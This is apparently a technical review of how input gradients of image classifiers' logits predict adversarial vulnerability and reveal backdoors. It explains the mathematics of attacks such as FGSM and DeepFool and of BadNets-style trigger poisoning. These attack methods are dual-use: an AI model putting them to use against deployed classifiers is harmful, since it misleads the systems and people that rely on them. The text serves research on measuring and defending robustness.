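# Input gradients of logits as a test for adversarial weaknesses and backdoors in neural networks

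## Logits, input gradients and two kinds of hidden weakness

Input-gradient analysis computes how fast each of a trained neural network's output scores rises or falls as each input value changes, and uses these rates to predict how the network will respond to small changes in the input. The calculation takes little computing and requires only the network's weights and an input. Researchers have applied it to two faults that ordinary testing misses. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the network's answer. The other is the backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Image classifiers are the natural place to start because pixel values vary almost continuously, so calculus applies to them directly.

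### From pixels to logits

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the list x has 3,072 entries, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network turns x into ten raw scores called logits, one per class. Z_k(x) is the logit of class k on input x, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

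A last step, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and that users read as probabilities:

P_k(x) = exp Z_k(x) / Σ_j exp Z_j(x)

With two classes and logits of 1.6 and 1.0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Softmax always keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

A class's logit and its probability can have different derivatives. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a class's probability can rise because its own logit rose or because the others fell. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to match a chosen class by optimising its raw score, because an optimiser could raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried optimising the probability, and the images were worse. Probabilities also change very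 little with the logits when a network is nearly certain. With two classes, the derivative of P is the derivative of the logit difference multiplied by P(1 − P), which is about 0.001 at P = 0.999.

### The input gradient and the linear prediction

The partial derivative ∂Z_k/∂x_i is the change in the logit Z_k divided by the change in one pixel value x_i, in the limit as the pixel change shrinks to zero and with all other pixel values held fixed. The input gradient ∇Z_k(x) contains one such derivative for each input value. Stacking the gradients of all the logits as rows gives the Jacobian, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

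Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole gradient of one logit in a single backward pass, so there is no need to change each of the 3,072 input values separately. The software differentiates the logit with respect to the pixels, rather than a loss (a measure of error) with respect to the weights as in training, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) does this by declaring the logit a temporary loss function, which any modern deep-learning package accepts.

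The gradient gives a prediction. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, the first-order Taylor approximation is

Z_k(x + δ) ≈ Z_k(x) + ∇Z_k(x)·δ

where the dot means: multiply each pixel's change by its partial derivative, and add up the products. The term ∇Z_k(x)·δ is the linear prediction of the change.

A classifier with two input pixels and two classes shows how this works and how it fails. Let Z_A = 6x₁x₂ + x₂, and let Z_B = 1 for every input. At the image x = (0.5, 0.4), Z_A is 1.6, so the classifier picks class A. The partial derivatives of Z_A are 6x₂ = 2.4 for the first pixel and 6x₁ + 1 = 4 for the second. If the first pixel is brightened by 0.01 and the second darkened by 0.02, the predicted linear change in Z_A is 2.4 × 0.01 − 4 × 0.02 = −0.056, which gives 1.544. The true value is 1.5428, so the prediction is off by 0.0012.

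When the same change is ten times larger, the linear prediction is −0.56, which leaves Z_A at 1.04, and class A should still win narrowly. The true value of Z_A is 0.92, so class B wins. The error grew a hundredfold, from 0.0012 to 0.12, because it comes from the product of the two changes, which the gradient at x leaves out. For any function with a derivative at x, the error shrinks faster than the perturbation as the perturbation approaches zero. But the existence of a derivative doesn't determine how small the perturbation must be for the error to be negligible.

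### Adversarial examples and backdoors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. A well-known ImageNet classifier labeled all their altered photographs "ostrich", although the photographs look unchanged to a person. The formal definition, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), requires only that the altered input be very close to the original and that the output be wrong.

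The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations that reduced accuracy to zero, and found ones of only about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about fifteen times stronger made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Nobody had designed the sensitivity that the search exploited, which arose from ordinary training on data that nobody had tampered with.

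A backdoor is a weakness that someone puts into a network deliberately. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network, or who downloads one ready-made. A malicious trainer adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images, changes their labels and trains the network on the altered and unaltered images together. The most common version also has a target class. Erichson and colleagues say that a network has a targeted backdoor if there is a fixed trigger Δx* and a class k* such that the network assigns x + Δx* to k*, whatever class it assigns to x alone. Some backdoors fall outside this definition. In one of the attacks that Gu and colleagues built, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up, so there was no single target class.

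They also trained a traffic-sign detector to treat a yellow square as a backdoor trigger, then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially. The two weaknesses also change the input differently, which matters for any method that uses gradients. Attackers usually compute a new adversarial perturbation for each image, changing nearly every pixel a little, whereas a backdoor trigger is the same for every image and typically changes a few pixels a lot. The smallest trigger in the digit experiments was one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise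 always dark, which changed one of the 784 input values by most of the brightness range.

### Why clean accuracy misses both

Test accuracy is an average over clean inputs, meaning inputs without a trigger or any other deliberate alteration. It depends only on which logit is largest at each of those inputs, so it doesn't measure how the network behaves between them. Adversarial examples lie close to test images but, according to Szegedy and colleagues, in low-probability pockets that random sampling rarely hits, so a test set of ordinary photographs will almost never contain one. Triggered images are absent because the attacker chooses a pattern that does not occur in the data. Gu and colleagues, for example, checked that the corner pixel they used as a trigger was dark in every unaltered digit.

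Their results show that a backdoor need not reduce a network's accuracy on clean images. The digit classifier without a backdoor had an average error of 0.50% on clean images, while the one with the next-digit backdoor had 0.48% and mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images as the attacker intended. Erichson and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where a network without a backdoor had 91.34% accuracy and one with a backdoor had 91.36%, with a trigger that worked 99.0% of the time. In both cases, test accuracy would have given a user no reason to prefer the network without the backdoor.

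A network with higher clean accuracy can be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack. They averaged 87.49% on clean images, about 12 points below the best undefended network. Their average fell to 53.44% under a standard set of attacks that can change each pixel value by up to eight gray levels (8/255 of the full range). The most robust of them scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that supplied these figures, now lists 73.10% as the best known estimate of that network's accuracy under attack, because a further attack succeeded on more images. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower.

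### A short history

The idea of controlling a network's input derivatives predates the study of either weakness. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun added a Jacobian-based term to the training loss so that small changes in the input would produce small changes in the output. They called the method double backpropagation. Their aim, both there and in the 1992 journal version, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, was better accuracy on new characters, not security. Simonyan and colleagues later used the gradient to explain a network's classifications. They replaced a deep network near a given image with its first-order Taylor approximation and ranked the pixels by the size of the class score's derivative with respect to each. The resulting saliency map shows where a small change would most affect the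 class score, and the highlighted pixels often trace the object. In 2019, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, showed that for small perturbations Drucker and Le Cun's penalty is equivalent to training on a certain kind of adversarial example.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then used the linear approximation to explain the weakness. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Suppose an output depends linearly on n inputs, with weights of average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the output. The output then grows by εmn. For the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, with weights of 0.001 and a change of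 one gray level (1/255), the output grows by about 0.59. If the directions are chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is around 0.0015. Using only the signs of the training loss's gradient, they made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In 2020, Erichson and colleagues used logit gradients to study backdoors, looking for unusually steep slopes at the trigger's pixels, and also ran experiments with random noise.

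### From one point to its surroundings

All of these uses start from a derivative at a single input and draw conclusions about other inputs. Those conclusions can be badly wrong, as the two-pixel classifier shows. We can add a backdoor to it by adding the term 50 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8) to Z_B. At the image (0.5, 0.4), the term and its slope are both zero, so the logits and gradients are unchanged and no calculation at that image can distinguish the two networks. At the all-white image (1, 1), the term raises Z_B from 1 to 11 while Z_A stays at 7, so the prediction changes from class A to class B.

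That function is contrived, and trained networks may be better behaved, but the evidence on them is mixed. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the logit gradients of three digit classifiers at the training images. Robustness improved, but at every penalty strength they tried, all three still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. They explain that such a penalty constrains the network only very near the training examples. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) considers the same objection, that a network could satisfy the constraint purely locally, and reports experiments in which ordinary training did not find such solutions. However, those experiments measured accuracy on clean data, which depends much less than adversarial robustness on how the network behaves around the training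 examples.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms could dominate for perturbations of finite size, but conclude from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested the linear approximation on image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They found that the response typically departs from the linear prediction at less than one gray level, and observe that most methods built on the approximation simply assume their perturbations are small enough. The two findings seem to conflict, since the attacks whose success gradients are supposed to predict are several gray levels in size, and triggers are larger still. This raises the question of when a measurement at one point tells us about behaviour some distance away.

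## How a gradient becomes a sensitivity score

The Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 30,720 entries at each image, too many to compare directly between images or networks. A sensitivity score reduces them to one number. To compute the score, a user has to choose which output to differentiate and which kind of perturbation to measure against, and these choices can change whether a network looks stable or fragile.

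### What the computation costs

A forward pass runs the image through the network to produce the logits. A backward pass can then start from any weighted sum of the logits, Σ_k u_k Z_k, and returns the same weighted sum of their gradients. Weights of 1 and −1 on two classes, and 0 on the rest, give the gradient of the margin between those two classes in one backward pass.

The full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class: ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, after a single forward pass. That is affordable for a few images. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, wanted to keep the Jacobian small throughout training, and considered the cost prohibitive for large problems. They needed only the matrix's overall size, which they measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

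‖J‖_F² = Σ_k ‖∇Z_k‖₂²

Here ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length.

A random projection estimates this quantity with one backward pass. Draw a random weight u_k for each class, independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. The backward pass returns Σ_k u_k ∇Z_k, whose squared length is Σ_j Σ_k u_j u_k (∇Z_j·∇Z_k). The product u_j u_k averages 0 when j and k differ and 1 when they are the same. On average, then, only the squared lengths of the individual gradients remain, and they add up to ‖J‖_F². Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use this version. Hoffman and colleagues rescale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and must then multiply the squared length by the number of classes, C. (Their algorithm includes the factor C, but one of their printed formulas omits it.)

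An estimate from a single projection can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues show that, for C classes, its variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. For ten classes that is 1.5 times, so the standard deviation can be about 1.2 times the true value. The error is largest when all the logit gradients lie along one line, and it disappears when they are perpendicular and equally long. It shrinks with the square root of the number of projections, and averaging over many images reduces it in the same way. With batches of 100 images, one projection per image produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for a larger CIFAR-10 network. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* had already reported that randomly projecting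 the Jacobian does not reduce accuracy. Someone scoring a single image has no batch to average over, so with ten classes they might as well run all ten backward passes.

### Logits, margins, probabilities and losses

Attack and training software usually differentiates the loss. For an image with label y, the standard cross-entropy loss is L = −log P_y, which the softmax formula turns into −Z_y + log Σ_j exp Z_j. The gradient of the second term is Σ_j P_j ∇Z_j, the average of the logit gradients weighted by probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

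∇L = Σ_j P_j ∇Z_j − ∇Z_y = Σ_{k≠y} P_k (∇Z_k − ∇Z_y)

So the loss gradient is a sum over the rivals k. Each rival contributes its margin gradient with the sign reversed, multiplied by the probability the network gives that rival. When the network is confident and correct, these probabilities are close to zero and the loss gradient nearly vanishes, however steep the logits are. With two classes and a margin of 20, the rival's probability is 1/(1 + e²⁰), so the loss gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times as long as the margin gradient. A score based on the loss gradient's length would make the image appear almost perfectly stable.

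This also distorts averages over images. The other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − P_y, so images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence dominate an average loss gradient, while those it classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little.

The gradient of the probability is P_y Σ_{k≠y} P_k (∇Z_y − ∇Z_k), and the factor P_y makes it vanish for very unlikely classes also. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest log-probabilities as a third option. The gradient of log P_y is −∇L. Taking the logarithm removes the factor P_y, which helps for an unlikely class but changes little for the predicted class of a confident network, where P_y is already close to 1.

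Most evidence on which choice works best comes from research on heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on a class score. One common method, Grad-CAM, computes this influence from gradients at a late layer of the network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM's probability heatmap is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps, with the same weights as in the formula above. A region that supports two classes equally therefore cancels out of the difference between their heatmaps, whereas a heatmap of one logit would highlight it. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested such methods on backdoored networks and found that gradient-based ones located the relevant pixels better with logits than with probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative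 Models* likewise found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

The margin gradient ∇Z_y − ∇Z_k subtracts the logit gradient of a rival class k, and no probability factor shrinks it. Its drawback is that the user must choose k or compute all C − 1 margins.

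### Changes to the logits that leave every decision the same

A stronger reason to prefer margins is that a single logit's gradient can change without any change in the model's predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every probability the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this changes every logit's gradient by ∇g(x), which can be anything, while the loss and its gradient stay the same. They conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own. The gradient of a margin doesn't have this problem, because a margin is a difference between logits and ∇g(x) cancels.

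The two-pixel classifier from the previous section had Z_A = 6x₁x₂ + x₂ and Z_B = 1. At the image (0.5, 0.4), the gradient of Z_A is (2.4, 4) and that of Z_B is zero. Subtracting 6x₁x₂ + x₂ from both logits makes Z_A equal to 0 for every image, so its gradient is zero everywhere, and the gradient of Z_B at (0.5, 0.4) becomes (−2.4, −4). The classifier still gives the same answer for every image, and the gradient of Z_A − Z_B is still (2.4, 4), but anyone who inspected only Z_A would conclude that class A had stopped depending on the pixels.

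Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to a real ImageNet classifier, VGG19. They increased every logit by ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The output probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM heatmaps of the logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Heatmaps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so provides no gradient to correct it.

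This makes it puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary trained networks look so orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that training makes exp Z_k behave, up to a constant, like a probability density over images of class k, although the training objective doesn't require this. ∇Z_k would then point towards images more typical of that class. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to fit such a density better, and less structured when they made the fit worse. If they are right, a logit gradient partly describes what a class looks like, rather than only what distinguishes it from other classes.

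The Frobenius norm has the same problem, since it adds up the squared gradients of individual logits. Subtracting the mean of all the logits from each one before differentiating fixes this, because it removes any function common to all of them. The squared Frobenius norm of the resulting centred Jacobian is 1/C times the sum of the squared lengths of the margin gradients, one for each pair of classes.

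Centring does not fix the scale. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes every logit and margin gradient ten times longer but leaves the predicted class the same for every image. The loss gradient can shrink instead. With two classes and a margin of 2, the rival class has a probability of about 0.12. After the multiplication, the margin is 20 and the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the loss gradient is nearly six million times shorter. Hoffman and colleagues encountered this problem with a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by 100 before softmax and then removes the division. The network appeared to resist gradient-based attacks, but proved fragile once the attack restored the division.

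A small Jacobian norm is weak evidence of stability by itself, because scaling down the logits reduces the norm without making any decision more stable. In the digit experiments of Hoffman and colleagues, a penalty on the Jacobian reduced its average norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Smaller logits alone could explain this result. But the penalised network was also more accurate on images with added random noise. Rescaling the logits cannot improve accuracy, so the penalty must have changed the decisions too.

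The length of a gradient also depends on the units of the input. Hoffman and colleagues divide pixel values by 0.3081 before the first layer, which makes the gradient with respect to the original pixels about 3.2 times as long as the gradient with respect to the divided values. Gradient lengths from two networks are therefore comparable only if both use the same units. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient removes the ambiguity in the logits' scale and gives an estimate of the distance to the class boundary.

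### The response to random noise

Let each pixel value change by an independent random amount δ_i with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To first order, the change in Z_k is Σ_i g_i δ_i, where g_i is the partial derivative of Z_k with respect to pixel value i. Each term has mean 0, so the sum does too. The variances of independent terms add, which gives a total of σ² Σ_i g_i². The standard deviation of the logit's linear response is therefore

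σ (Σ_i g_i²)^(1/2) = σ‖∇Z_k‖₂

Erichson and colleagues checked this formula on CIFAR-10 networks, including a backdoored one. At each noise strength they drew 1,000 noise samples, measured the spread of the logit's changes, and compared it with the straight line predicted from the gradient, using resampling to obtain error bounds. (Their text prints the exponent as −1/2, but it should be +1/2, because a standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) The measured spread matched the prediction when σ was sufficiently small. This must happen for any network that is differentiable at the image, so the agreement mainly confirms that the gradients and the formula are correct. The noise strength at which the match fails depends on the network and has to be measured. Because the predicted change has zero mean, if noise systematically pushes images towards one class, the cause must be nonlinear.

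The expected squared change, summed over all the logits, is σ²‖J‖_F². The Frobenius norm therefore measures how far the whole list of logits moves, on average, under noise that favours no direction. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, use this relation in reverse to estimate ‖J‖_F². They add weak Gaussian noise to the input, measure the squared change in the output, average it over draws and divide by σ². This requires no backward pass, so it works for someone who can only submit inputs and read the logits. The noise must be weak enough for the linear prediction to hold.

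### Singular directions

The Frobenius norm combines the responses in all directions, but a network may respond to only a few. Singular value decomposition separates these directions. The first right singular vector of the Jacobian is the change to the image, of length 1, that moves the logits furthest to first order, and the first singular value s₁ is the distance they move. The second vector is the most effective direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖J‖_F². A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, so its Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, and at least 3,062 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions have no first-order effect on any logit. The largest singular value, s₁, therefore lies between ‖J‖_F/√10 and ‖J‖_F.

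Walker and colleagues summarise the spread of the singular values by an effective rank, ‖J‖_F²/s₁², which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and C when all are equal. They study data so sparse that a network can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others. They prove that, if the sizes of the Jacobian and the constant terms are limited, the best classifier for such data has an effective rank of 1 at every training image, and each logit gradient is a multiple of the image.

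Whether a high or low rank is better depends on the task. Chung and Kim (2026) computed the effective rank of the Jacobian for 26 pretrained image encoders in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*. The rank had a correlation of 0.69 with performance at matching shapes to positions, while standard measures of how evenly the encoders spread out their features had correlations of about 0.1 or less. That task requires sensitivity because the encoder has to tell different arrangements apart.

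A classifier's Jacobian needs centring before its singular vectors can be interpreted. If all the logits include the same steep function g(x), the first singular vector points almost exactly along ∇g(x), even though g(x) does not affect the classifier's decisions.

### The worst perturbation within a budget

Random noise mostly cancels itself out, whereas an attacker can choose the sign of every change. Suppose that each pixel value may change by at most ε. The contribution g_i δ_i is then at most ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. Adding up the pixels, the largest possible linear change is

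ε Σ_i |g_i| = ε‖∇Z_k‖₁

The sum of absolute values is the dual norm for this budget, and other budgets have other dual norms. If the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most ε, the best perturbation follows the gradient itself and changes the logit by ε‖∇Z_k‖₂. If the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, the best perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient, and the logit changes by ε max_i |g_i|. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the general rule for the loss: a limit on the p-norm of the perturbation goes with the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. To attack a margin, the attacker uses the margin's gradient and reverses the signs of the perturbation.

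The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, applies the per-pixel rule to the loss. It replaces x with x + ε sign(∇L), which takes one forward and one backward pass. With two classes, the loss gradient is a negative multiple of the margin gradient, so its signs are exactly those that lower the margin fastest. This holds even when the network is so confident that the loss gradient is only two billionths the length of the margin gradient, unless the computer rounds its entries to zero. The loss gradient's length therefore becomes useless as a score long before its direction does. With more classes, FGSM uses a mixture of the gradients for the incorrect classes, weighted by probability, and the resulting direction may not be the best one for any single class. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small sign steps and recomputes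 the gradient after each.

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, every entry of a logit's gradient has size 0.01, and ε and σ are both 8/255, or about 0.031. The Euclidean length of the gradient is 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, so random noise typically moves the logit by about 0.017. The absolute values of the entries add up to 30.72, so the sign perturbation moves it by about 0.96. Matching the gradient's signs therefore makes the change √3072 ≈ 55 times as large, although the typical change per pixel is the same. Both figures are linear predictions, and the larger one may be less reliable, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks to be less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

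The ratio depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. Suppose a second network's gradient has the same length, 0.55, but lies entirely within a 3-by-3 colour patch, the size of a trigger that Erichson and colleagues used, and spreads evenly over the patch's 27 values. Noise still moves the logit by 0.017, so a noise score cannot distinguish the two gradients. The sign perturbation moves the logit by only 0.09, which makes the second network look about ten times safer than the first. But if an attacker may change those 27 values by the whole pixel range, the linear prediction is 2.9, compared with 0.27 for the same patch in the first network. A change that large may be far outside the range where the prediction holds, but it reverses the ranking of the two networks. A per-pixel limit therefore suits adversarial examples but can understate the danger from a small, strong trigger.

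Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* that the size and concentration of a network's sensitivity both affect how easily it can be exploited. They attacked four networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 input values, changing at most ten values. The easiest network to exploit had its sensitivity spread over about four directions, but it amplified changes more strongly than the network whose sensitivity was concentrated in about one. That network was harder to exploit because its design limited how far its output could move. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded.

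The number of input values, d, also matters, but less than in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, which held the average size of the weights fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. For a single neuron connected to every input value, the typical weight has a size of about 1/√d. The sign perturbation then changes the neuron's output by about ε√d, whereas noise changes it by about σ regardless of d. A typical ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the start of training this neuron would be about seven times as sensitive to the worst perturbation on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but no more sensitive to noise.

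## Predicting the smallest perturbation that changes the answer

A perturbation changes the network's answer only when a rival class's logit overtakes the predicted class's, so a steep margin gradient matters little if the margin is large. Dividing the margin by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce it gives an estimate of the image's distance from the nearest class boundary, in units of pixel value.

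### The margin divided by its slope

Let y be the predicted class and M_k(x) = Z_y(x) − Z_k(x) its margin over a rival k. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the linear prediction allows the margin to fall by at most ε‖∇M_k(x)‖₁, the budget multiplied by the dual norm. The rival draws level when this fall equals the margin, which happens at ε = M_k/‖∇M_k‖₁. The answer changes as soon as any rival catches up, so the estimate for the image is the smallest of these ratios:

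ε̂(x) = min over k ≠ y of M_k(x) / ‖∇M_k(x)‖₁

When the limit is on Euclidean length, ‖∇M_k‖₂ replaces ‖∇M_k‖₁. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this version geometrically. The images at which Z_y = Z_k form a surface, and a tangent plane g = 0 approximates it near the point of contact. The distance from a point to this plane is |g|/‖∇g‖₂, where g is a linear function that approximates the margin close to the surface.

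Suppose the margin over the only close competing class is 1.5, and each of the 3,072 coordinates of the margin's gradient has size 0.02. The absolute values add up to 61.44, so the estimated smallest change per pixel value is 1.5/61.44 ≈ 0.0244, or about 6.2 gray levels. The gradient's Euclidean length is 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.11, so the estimated length of the shortest perturbation is 1.5/1.11 ≈ 1.35. Both estimates describe the same perturbation, since changing 3,072 values by 0.0244 each gives a length of 1.35. If the gradient were uneven, they would describe different perturbations, because the shortest Euclidean perturbation changes the pixels with the largest gradients most.

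A class other than the runner-up may need the smallest perturbation. A third class that trails by 3, twice as far as the runner-up, would be closer if its margin gradient were three times as long. Its estimated Euclidean distance would then be 0.90. Finding the smallest distance therefore requires all C − 1 margin gradients, although a user with a thousand classes might check only the few with the highest logits.

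The true distance can be larger or smaller than the estimate. The two-pixel classifier, with Z_A = 6x₁x₂ + x₂ and Z_B = 1, has a margin of 0.6 at the image (0.5, 0.4), and the absolute values of the margin's gradient add up to 6.4. The predicted distance is therefore 0.6/6.4 ≈ 0.094 per pixel. Both pixels actually have to darken by 0.104 before the answer changes to B, because the margin falls more slowly as they darken.

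*Neural Expansion* (2026) derives an exact formula by keeping the term that the linear prediction leaves out. Along a fixed direction, let s be the predicted fall in the margin per unit of distance, and let R be the true margin minus the predicted one at the point where the answer first changes. The distance to that point is then (M + R)/s. In the two-pixel case R is about 0.065, and (0.6 + 0.065)/6.4 gives the correct 0.104. When R is negative, the boundary is closer than the linear estimate, so the network is more fragile than that estimate suggests. Any limit on the size of R gives a lower bound on the distance, but the formula can't replace a search because computing R requires knowing where the boundary is.

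A guarantee can also come from using the steepest gradient near the image x instead of the gradient at x. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues restate a theorem of this kind that Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017. No perturbation of size ε can change the answer if, for every rival, the margin exceeds ε times the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within distance ε of x. For the two-pixel classifier, this guarantees that changes of up to 0.081 per pixel cannot change the answer. Finding the largest gradient in a region with thousands of dimensions is much harder than computing the gradient at one image.

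On trained networks, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linear estimate was generally well below the true distance unless the point was within 0.01 of a boundary. For someone checking a network, this is safer than an overestimate, which would make the network look more robust than it is. Searching along the gradient's direction for the point where the answer changed gave a much better approximation of the distance. This search needs only forward passes after the first gradient is computed.

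### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn the linear estimate into an attack by recomputing it after each step. For Euclidean length, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x, and note the predicted class y.
2. At the current image x_i, compute all the logits and their gradients, and from them the margin M_k and its gradient for every rival k.
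3. Choose the rival l with the smallest ratio M_l/‖∇M_l‖₂.
4. Move straight to the predicted boundary with that rival, by adding r_i = −M_l ∇M_l / ‖∇M_l‖₂² to the image.
5. If the network still answers y, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and add up the steps.

In practice the steps often converge to a point on the boundary rather than beyond it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. For a per-pixel limit, the algorithm changes every pixel value by the same amount, M_l/‖∇M_l‖₁, in whichever direction lowers the margin.

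A linear classifier would need only one step, because its predicted boundary is its true boundary. In a nonlinear network the gradient changes along the way, so the first step can stop short of the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, the first step has length 0.1286 and is predicted to bring the margin to zero, but it leaves a margin of 0.044. A second step, computed from the gradient at the new point, reduces the margin to 0.0003. The total perturbation then has length 0.1395, and the 2% enlargement takes the input across the boundary. With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, which is why the error falls quickly once it is small.

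Each DeepFool step moves toward the boundary that looks nearest from the current image, so the total perturbation may not be the shortest possible. The nearest point on the two-pixel classifier's boundary is 0.1389 away, slightly closer than the point DeepFool reaches. The gap could be larger in a deep network if the first step goes in a bad direction. But once DeepFool has changed the answer, it has found an actual adversarial example, so the length of its perturbation is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. A one-step estimate may be less than that distance.

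Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks and found that it usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for a per-pixel limit and the researchers used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. When they measured the largest change to any pixel instead, FGSM's perturbations were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The slower search of Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations of almost the same length on that CIFAR-10 network, 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

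A loose estimate can also mislead someone comparing networks. In another experiment, they continued training the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training. DeepFool also detected a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which FGSM missed.

### Why more pixels bring the boundary closer

The two ImageNet networks in the DeepFool tests needed perturbations of 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's length, roughly a tenth of the figures for CIFAR-10. The networks were different, and ImageNet has a thousand classes, so there are many more wrong classes the answer could change to. ImageNet images also have far more pixels, which alone should reduce the distance, because the denominator ‖∇M_k‖₁ adds up one term for every input value. Unless the terms shrink at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the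 number of input values, the sum grows with d and the estimated distance falls.

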